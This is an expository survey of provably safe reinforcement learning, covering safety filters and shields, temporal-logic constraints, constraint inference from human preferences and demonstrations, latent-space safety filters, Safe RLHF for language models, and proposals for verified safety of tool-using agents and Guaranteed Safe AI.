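| Knowledge behind the check | The rules, neighbouring signs, measured speeds | Sensitivities of this network | Stopping behaviour of the arm, top speed of a person |
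| Correction | A permitted speed limit | A change in reactive power | A complete stop or another verified movement |
| Actions | Five values per sign | Continuous device settings | Continuous movements |

An engineer who applied the arm's filter to the voltage problem could keep its basic rule, which is to execute the proposed action if it passes the check and a backup action otherwise. The proof by induction would also still hold, provided that the new check met its conditions. But the engineer would have to replace the check, because it calculates distances and stopping times, and the backup action, because a power network has no equivalent of standing still. Disconnecting customers would end an overvoltage, but it would also cut off the supply that the network exists to provide.

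Moving a method to a new setting is easier within the same field. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on eight signs along seven simulated miles, then used it for all 67 real signs. They could do this because the agents share one policy, and each uses only information from its own sign and neighbouring signs. The 10 mph rule would still apply on another American freeway, but the rule against isolated peaks is a local requirement. Tasks in power systems are less uniform. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) cites separate methods for voltage control, frequency control, emergency load shedding and load restoration.

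### What 47 papers cover

Krasowski and colleagues give the best count of this specialisation. They searched two databases, found 620 papers, and judged 160 relevant from the titles and abstracts. After reading those more closely, they classified the methods in 47 of them as provably safe. Only 20 of the 47 papers present an application-independent method. The table shows which applications the 47 papers used to demonstrate their methods. The entries add up to 56 because some papers used more than one.

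| Application | Papers |
|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 18 |
| Aerial vehicles | 11 |
| Standard control benchmarks | 8 |
| Power systems | 6 |
| Robotic manipulation | 3 |
| Grid-world games | 3 |
| Other, such as mobile robots and computer networks | 7 |

The claim that a method is independent of the application is often based more on its mathematics than on tests. For most of the 20 general methods, the survey lists only one or two test systems, usually a quadrotor, a pendulum or a car following another. At most six of the 47 papers include an experiment on a physical machine.

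The safety rules are also narrow. In most papers, the system must either stay near a fixed point or reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Krasowski and colleagues contrast this with real traffic rules, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off safely but quickly when it turns green.

The count leaves out methods that only verify a policy after training and those that use a dynamics model to improve the policy, so it does not cover all work with guarantees. Two newer reviews cover different sets of studies and do not update the figure of 47. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed analysed 49 studies on testing techniques, published between 2013 and May 2025. They also list the lack of real-world validation among the main gaps. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) screened the literature systematically, but only for robots that have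 to touch their surroundings.

Some recent work has been tested on hardware, including *SEVI* and *Real-DRL* (2025), the latter in an indoor experiment with a real four-legged robot. Much of the rest has been tested only in simulation. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves fast-changing continuous environments, and with them real-world autonomous systems, to future work. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis with experiments in the CARLA driving simulator, claims the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. This can be true only in a narrow sense of "shielding", since Krasowski and colleagues mark more than half of the driving papers they review as using high-fidelity simulators.

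### The case for specialisation

Specialising a method to one application often makes a proof feasible, because the proof can use the application's structure. The 34 signs in one direction of I-24 have $5^{34}$ possible combinations of speed limits, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is too many for any program to check. But the 10 mph rule links only neighbouring signs, so a program can start at the downstream end and check five values per sign, 170 in total. The lowest limit, 30 mph, always passes this check, so the mask always leaves each agent at least one permitted action.

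Other applications allow different simplifications. In the usual steady-state model of a distribution network, voltages depend on the present loads and device settings and have no equivalent of momentum. For voltage limits alone, checking the next step can therefore be enough, whereas the vehicle's check must cover its whole stopping distance. Under the industrial standard, the robot arm is considered safe once it stops, so the filter need not predict what people will do afterward.

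General techniques do without these shortcuts and need a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues consider Hamilton–Jacobi reachability infeasible beyond four state variables unless the system has special structure. Faster methods assume a particular structure. One robot-arm method in their survey can correct actions with a quadratic program only because its model and constraints are linear. Robust predictive filters for fast machines are also often limited to linear systems.

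Some of the specialisation is also unavoidable, because the rules belong to the application. For example, speed limits on American highway signs may drop by only 10 mph at a time. A general algorithm could not have derived this rule, so someone had to look it up in the manual.

The drawback of application-specific methods is the labour they require. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods require expertise in formal verification, and they call for modular, automatic tools that leave fewer decisions to the engineer. They also found that application-specific methods are hard to compare, which makes it difficult for a newcomer to a field to know which existing filter to adapt. Software could do more of the work of turning rules into filters, but people will always have to supply the rules.

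### Temporal logic as a common language

A shared language for the rules would let the same software read all of them. The linear temporal logic used for shields is the obvious candidate. With G for "at every step", simplified rules for the three systems are

$$G(\ell_i \le \ell_{i-1} + 10), \qquad G(0.95 \le v_j \le 1.05), \qquad G(\text{contact} \rightarrow \text{at rest}),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the limit on sign $i$, $\ell_{i-1}$ is the limit on the next sign downstream, and $v_j$ is the voltage at node $j$ relative to its nominal value.

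Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use such formulas to train policies without a shield or a dynamics model. Their program, ACQL, works as follows:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton that keeps track of the agent's progress through the task.
2. It finds the automaton states from which the task can no longer succeed. Avoiding them becomes the safety constraint, which may differ from one stage of the task to the next. The other conditions supply the subgoals.
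3. The agent learns to predict two quantities for each action, the future reward and the smallest safety margin that it will ever have from then on.
4. Among the actions with a positive predicted margin, the agent chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

To learn the smallest margin $M$, the program moves its prediction towards

$$\kappa \min\{m(s,a),\ M(s',a')\} + (1-\kappa)\,m(s,a),$$

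where $m$ is the present margin, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\kappa$ rises towards 1 during training. With $\kappa = 1$, this is the same recursion as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but ACQL learns it from experience and ignores worst-case disturbances. A lower value makes the prediction short-sighted. If the present margin is 10 and the future minimum is −2, the target is 4 for $\kappa = 0.5$, so an action that leads to a violation would look safe. With $\kappa = 0.9$ the target is −0.8, and the agent would reject the action.

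Manganaris and colleagues tested five types of task on three simulated robots, with five training runs of 5 million steps each. The table gives the average success rates for the three types that include a safety constraint.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and avoid a region | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
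| Keep circling between two goals and avoid a region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Neither of the two competing methods exceeded 15 per cent on any of these combinations. When Manganaris and colleagues changed their own method to predict the usual sum of costs instead of the smallest margin, its average success on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75 to 5 per cent.

They also trained a policy to move a robot arm to three points inside a cabinet, in order, without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then used it on the real arm. With only 16 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulated cabinet also matched the real one exactly.

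To move ACQL to a new task, an engineer has to write the formula, specify the subgoals and define a numerical measure for every condition, such as the distance to the table. ACQL also needs a simulator or a machine on which violations during training are acceptable. Its proof shows only that learning eventually converges to a policy that avoids violations where possible, and it assumes finitely many states and actions, which isn't true of the robots in the tests. The formula can therefore be used on a new system, but without a strict guarantee. A shield can provide one from the same kind of formula, but only with a model of that system.

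### Building the filter automatically

Software can already do part of the construction if a model is available. Krasowski and colleagues used the same algorithm to compute the control invariant sets for their pendulum and quadrotor benchmarks, but someone still had to supply the equations of motion, the constraints and the disturbance bound. Their filter also described each set by its flat faces, which limits the filter to systems with few variables.

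Their survey describes a 2019 method by Li and colleagues that translates a temporal logic formula into an automaton, then uses the automaton to construct a control barrier function and a reward that guides learning. Robot arms safely learned a cooperative task with it, in one of the few physical experiments the survey lists. The engineer writes the formula instead of the barrier function, but the filter still needs a dynamics model to predict an action's effect. Krasowski and colleagues add that the effort of synthesising a barrier function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

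Fulton and Platzer, whose runtime monitors detect a wrong model, have also automated part of the modelling. Their program can generate candidate models, and a later version of their method stays safe as long as at least one of the supplied models is correct at all times. They tested this version on adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. The engineer no longer has to pick the right model, but the guarantee fails if none of the supplied models matches the true behaviour.

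### Carrying caution from one task to the next

An agent could reuse what it has learned about danger, so that designers need not build a new filter for each task. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) train an agent under a series of rules that start strict and gradually loosen. In their grid world, modelled on Minecraft, the agent first learns never to touch lava. A later rule permits lava once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, because it can then build a bridge.

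Each rule is a small automaton called a safeguard, which reads labels such as "lava" or "wood" as the agent moves. If a label breaks the rule, the automaton enters a state it can never leave, and the agent receives a penalty. When the agent first reaches a stage of the rules, it starts from what it learned at earlier stages, with less weight on the more distant ones, and then adjusts to the new rule.

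In the grid world, the agent earned about as much reward as one without safeguards and committed far fewer violations. It also committed fewer than an agent given only the final, most complicated rule. In ViZDoom, a shooting game that the agent sees only as images, the method matched the reward of ordinary training and had the fewest violations of the four methods compared. Omi and colleagues also applied it to a small language model, GPT-2, which learned to correct security queries for program code.

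The safeguards act only through the reward and cannot block an action, so violations still occurred. Omi and colleagues present a theorem that the best policy under this reward also has the highest chance of staying safe, provided that some safe policy exists. The theorem requires only that the penalty be lower than the ordinary reward, which is enough if the ordinary reward is constant but not if it varies. For example, an agent might gain 10 points once by breaking a rule and then lose 0.01 points at every later step, while staying safe earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the violation is worth about 9 points, so the best policy breaks the rule. The size of the penalty therefore still needs tuning for each task.

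Designers also have to write every safeguard by hand, put them in a useful order and make sure the agent can recognise the labels. Missing a label is as dangerous here as missing a pedestrian is for a camera-based filter. The transfer experiments in the two games cover only successive rules for the same environment, so they provide no evidence that caution learned on one kind of machine would help on another.

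## Learning the constraint from people, and the case of language models

Engineers can write down the rule for a road sign or a voltage, but nobody has a formula for recognising an uncomfortable ride, a bag that is about to spill its contents, or an answer that helps someone do harm. People usually recognise such cases when they see them, so in constraint inference a program tries to learn the constraint from their judgements or behaviour. This saves much of the work of specifying safety for each application, but any proof then applies to the learned constraint, which may differ from what people meant.

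### Preferences between runs

People find it easier to compare two runs than to put a number on the danger in one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, turn such comparisons into a cost function. Their method, PbCRL, has four steps:

1. **Labels.** For each pair of recorded runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, a person states which one is safer and whether each is acceptable at all.
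2. **Cost function.** A neural network assigns a cost to every step, and $\hat C(\tau)$ is the total for a run. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:
$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$
3. **Limit.** The labels for single runs set the zero point. Training pushes the cost of acceptable runs below zero and that of unacceptable runs above it.
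4. **Policy.** A Lagrangian method trains the policy to keep the expected learned cost at or below zero. Meanwhile, people label a few of its new runs to correct the network.

Comparisons show the order of the costs but not their size, and a cost budget limits the average, which depends on size. Suppose the true limit is 20. Nine runs out of ten cost 10 each, and the tenth, a chain of collisions, costs 200. The average is 29, so the policy breaks the limit. A network that gives each of the nine runs a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 2 puts them all in the right order and on the right side of zero, but its average is −0.7, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Even error-free labels can't expose this mistake, because they fit any stretching of the scale that preserves the order and the zero point.

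Training does little to correct this. Once an unacceptable run has a learned cost of 5, the model gives it a 99.3 per cent probability of being unacceptable, and the gradient that would raise its cost further is only 0.007. Li and colleagues therefore replace $\sigma(\hat C)$ with $\sigma(\hat C - \delta)$ for unacceptable runs. With $\delta = 1$, the gradient at the same point is 0.018. They prove that this change gives every unacceptable run a higher learned cost than the ordinary loss would. This helps, but the theorem doesn't show that the average is correct. In the example, the average would show a violation only if the tenth run had a learned cost above 9.

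Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that have to reach a goal, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. The table shows the true cost of the finished policies, with the reward in brackets, averaged over five training runs.

| Task and cost limit | Training with the true cost | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, limit 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
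| Push, limit 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Button, limit 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

The method used 20,000 labels, 18,000 of them before policy training began. Without the other 2,000, the cost was 22.7 on the Goal task and 37.5 on the Push task, both above the limit.

In these robot experiments, a program with access to the true cost supplied the labels instead of people, so the labels contained no mistakes or disagreements. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. The recorded runs also came from an agent that had trained with the true cost. The results show that comparisons can recover a constraint that someone has already written down, but not whether they can recover one that exists only in people's judgement.

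### Demonstrations without unsafe examples

Labelled comparisons require unsafe runs, which somebody would have to produce on a real machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the constraint from experts who never break it. Their idea is that an expert who gives up reward must have a reason. For example, if the reward favours speed but an expert driver always starts braking well before a wall, there is probably a rule against braking later.

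Their method, CF-KKT, works as follows:

1. A network learns the dynamics from the demonstrations.
2. The program takes a stretch of 24 expert steps, changes the actions at random and simulates the result with the learned dynamics. It does this 64 times for each stretch.
3. To the reward of each variant, it adds an estimate of the reward still to come. It keeps the variants that would earn more than the expert's own actions.
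4. Another network learns a constraint that these variants break and the demonstrations satisfy. Its training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. They help to place the boundary, because a constraint can influence an optimal expert only where the expert is right at the limit.

The robot never executes the variants. A variant that earns more reward than an optimal expert must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done the same and earned more. This proof requires a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and an exact estimate of future reward, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of these to hold exactly. In their five simulated walking and running tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected variants contained a real violation.

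If a driver brakes early out of habit, this method would treat later braking as forbidden even where it is safe. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous, and this can happen when the hazard offers no extra reward, because the expert had no reason to go near it and the demonstrations contain no evidence of it. The hazard will then be missing from the learned constraint if someone reuses it with a different reward.

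In the same five tasks, policies trained with the learned constraint violated the true constraint in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps. For ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from possibly unsafe data, the range was 82 to 170. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint without unsafe data, but they then trained the policies on another 200,000 recorded transitions that may contain violations. They also assumed that the reward was known. When they used a learned reward instead, violations increased on most tasks, even when they trained it to match the true reward's gradients.

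Both sources of information were necessary. With only the simulated variants, the learned constraint rejected every transition in the test data, and with only the optimality conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

Learning a constraint takes much less data when an engineer knows its form and lacks only a number. From a single demonstration, Zhang and colleagues recovered the exact size of a quadcopter's obstacle and estimated a running robot's position limit as −2.98 instead of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, they got −2.05, which is wrong but stricter than the true limit. ICSDICE's estimate for that robot was −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

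### What a proof about a learned constraint covers

Let $S$ be the set of states that people consider acceptable, and $\hat S$ the set that the learned constraint accepts. A perfect safety filter can prove that the system never leaves $\hat S$. The system is safe in the intended sense only if

$$\hat S \subseteq S,$$

and no analysis of the policy or the dynamics can establish this, because it is a claim about what people want.

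In the Button task, the policy trained with the standard Bradley–Terry model met the learned constraint but violated the true one. Its learned cost was −0.5, below the limit of zero, while its true cost was 50.8 against a limit of 40. A better training algorithm would not have helped, since the policy already satisfied the learned constraint. The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either, because the Bradley–Terry cost model classified 82 per cent of runs correctly, compared with 80 per cent for PbCRL, whose policy stayed within the true limit.

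Training also tends to steer the policy towards errors in the learned constraint. If the constraint wrongly accepts a dangerous but high-reward state, maximising reward will lead the policy there. Zhang and colleagues' experiments in two-dimensional mazes show a mild form of this. The area that CF-KKT marked as unsafe overlapped the truly unsafe area by 71 per cent on average, measured as their intersection divided by their union. If both areas were the same size, the learned map would miss about 17 per cent of the unsafe one. A planner that used these maps to find short paths spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 0 to 6 per cent with the true map.

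More labels can reduce the error, but they give at best a probabilistic guarantee for situations like the ones people labelled. The labels are also limited by the people who give them. Someone comparing two videos cannot account for a hazard that neither video shows, and two passengers may disagree about what counts as a comfortable ride.

### Safety filters that work on camera images

It is easy to see that a bag has spilled, but very hard to write equations for the bag, its contents and the gripper. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter for such cases from recorded images:

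1. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state. A transition network predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the action. Together they form a world model, which is a dynamics model learned from observations.
2. People label the recorded images that show a failure. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be negative for those images and positive for the rest.
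3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the value
$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$
4. The filter executes the task policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a chosen threshold. Otherwise a learned safety policy takes over.

The formula is the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion with latent states in place of physical ones. A negative value means that the system will fail even if it acts as safely as it can (Cao and Bansal, 2026, *When World Models Lie*). The filter can therefore react before anything has gone visibly wrong. In one simulated run, a robot knocked two blocks hard enough to topple them. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

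Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets. The task policy had wrongly learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Over 15 runs with the filter and 15 without, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, from 11 to 4. In three of those 4 runs, less than 5 per cent of the sweets fell out, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85 per cent. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards and did not hinder a policy that already lifted it properly.

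Such a filter still enforces one fixed rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a new rule while the robot is running by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the program treats many recorded images as possible constraints. In use, it compares latent states with the user's image, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a state must be to count as a failure. This makes the rule much easier to change, but the robot still needs a world model that covers the situation in the image.

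### What the latent state leaves out

A reachability proof needs the true state and a bound on the worst disturbance, and a latent filter has neither. The filter's recursion averages over the predicted next states instead of taking the worst, and its encoder, transition network, classifier and value function are all learned approximations. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would give assurances only with respect to the training data.

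Gaps in that data can make the filter too cautious or too lax. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the data for a simulated car, the filter rejected every state in which the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the dangerous case, a filter that is too lax, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their data contained no runs in which the robot entered the failure region. When they simulated a path into that region, the world model predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place.

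Even when predictions are accurate, a filter may fail because the encoder has discarded information the filter needs. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, any filter that reads only this state must treat them alike, and so gets one of them wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a randomly placed block is visible only in the camera images. If the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs, each calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

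| Use of the safety labels | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on top of the finished world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| To train the world model itself | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 per cent with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6 and 1 per cent.

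The ordinary world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and in doing so it retained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter classified the push correctly in both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs.

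The calibration provides a probabilistic guarantee, but the guarantee averages over all kinds of hazard, so a filter can accept 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block and still meet a level of 2 per cent overall. The level also applies to one action at a time, so the risk adds up over a run. The calibration data came from random actions, and a planner proposes different ones. Mootz and colleagues leave that problem, and tests on hardware, to future work.

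### Safe RLHF and its successors

Language models are the best-known case in which the constraint has no formula. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. This single score has to cover aims that can conflict. For example, clear instructions for making a weapon would be helpful to the person asking but harmful to others.

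Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to separate the two aims. In the terms of a CMDP, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The method has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, using the Bradley–Terry model, with negative costs for safe answers and positive costs for unsafe ones.
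3. The language model learns to raise the expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected cost within its limit.

Li and colleagues applied PbCRL to the same problem. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on the Safe RLHF data, which contains real human judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, judged the answers. Their comparison included RLSF, an earlier method that learns a cost of either 0 or 1 for each step.

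| Method | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Both constrained methods at the bottom of the table beat PPO on helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the constraint did not have to make the answers less useful. But the learned cost is a poor guide to harm. PPO's average cost is below zero, which would satisfy a limit of zero, yet its harmlessness win rate is far lower than Safe RLHF's. PbCRL beats Safe RLHF by 5.6 percentage points on harmlessness, although their costs are nearly the same. Li and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and results for such a small model may not hold for much larger ones.

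As with any cost budget, you can't tell much about the worst cases from the average cost, which for a language model also depends on which prompts people send. Someone looking for harmful answers will choose the prompts on which the model does worst, and the training budget doesn't limit the cost on those prompts.

### State, dynamics and safe set for an agent with tools

A chatbot's answer is a single action, but an agent that sends emails, edits files and runs programs changes its surroundings over many steps. A safety filter for such an agent would therefore need a counterpart to every part of a vehicle's safety filter.

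| Part of the filter | Vehicle and wall | Agent with text and tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Files, accounts, permissions and sent messages, as well as the conversation |
| Dynamics model | Effect of the brakes | Effect of each command, and people's reactions to each message |
| Safe set | States in which the vehicle can still stop | Situations in which no serious harm has occurred and the agent can still avoid it |
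| Backup policy | Full braking | Stopping work or restoring a saved copy |

Some of this is easier than in robotics, where nobody can undo a crash. A program can restore a deleted file from a backup, or run a command on an isolated copy of the system and inspect the result before touching the original. If the copy matches the original in every relevant way, it is an exact simulator. Other parts are much harder. Nobody can take back an email once someone has read it, and no useful disturbance bound covers everything the reader might do next.

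Stopping is not always a safe backup either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in neither the old system nor the new one. As with a drone in the air, the filter must make sure before each step that the agent can still finish or reverse what it has started.

Strict guarantees are realistic for narrow rules about an agent's tools. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may send emails, but must never send one after reading the file. Each action is harmless alone, so a check of only the current action would miss the violation. A shield can enforce the rule by recording whether the agent has read the file. The agent always has a permitted action, because it may do nothing. The guarantee fails if another tool can send data, such as a command line that can upload files. The engineer therefore has to list every effect of every tool,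 just as the shield for the water tank needs a model that allows everything the real tank can do.

This shield does not check the content of emails. Recognising a deceptive or dangerous message takes a learned filter, which brings back the problem of missing information. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if a backup exists but otherwise could destroy a year's work. A filter whose only input is the conversation must classify the deletion the same way in both cases if the conversation is the same. Checking whether the backup exists can fix this, but more training on conversations cannot.

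### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general, with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. The robot-arm filter by Thumm and colleagues already has all three: a model of how the arm and nearby people can move, the rule that the arm must be at rest on contact, and a program that checks each movement.

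One objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model for a general-purpose system, because its surroundings include people, markets and other software, and no amount of data can prove that a model covers all of their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition partly answers this by not requiring a complete model. The detail needed depends on the specification and on how people use the system. The model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. It may be a set of models or a probability distribution over models.

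This answer is convincing for the rule about the confidential file, where the relevant effects are few and an engineer can list them. It is much weaker for a specification such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm", because the relevant effects include whatever any reader might do with a response. A model that overestimates these effects would include a possible harmful use of almost every chemistry lesson, and the verifier would reject nearly everything. The vehicle's filter has the same problem when it must assume that every road is icy.

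Another objection is that nobody can write "serious harm" as a formula. The definition allows a set of specifications, so the verifier could require the system to satisfy many candidates at once. This protects people only if at least one candidate is as strict as what they meant. Candidates learned from the same labels may share a mistake, such as underestimating the harm in rare but severe cases.

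Verification may also require too much computation, because a large neural network is too complicated to analyze exhaustively. The safety filters' proof by induction holds for any policy, which suggests that the verifier can check each proposed action instead of analyzing the network. Accepting a bound on the probability of a violation instead of a strict proof makes the task easier again, but violations can then add up over many actions, as they do under a cost budget.

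Some researchers are more optimistic about learning the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build two descriptions of their environment as they learn, one that predicts what will happen and a simpler symbolic one that a program can verify. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites methods that measure the error of such simplified models, and others that use learned local dynamics to improve a policy with a safety guarantee. These results make verified learning more plausible in environments that an agent can sample thoroughly. They help less with rare events or people's reactions to a new kind of system, because the agent then has little or no data for measuring the error.
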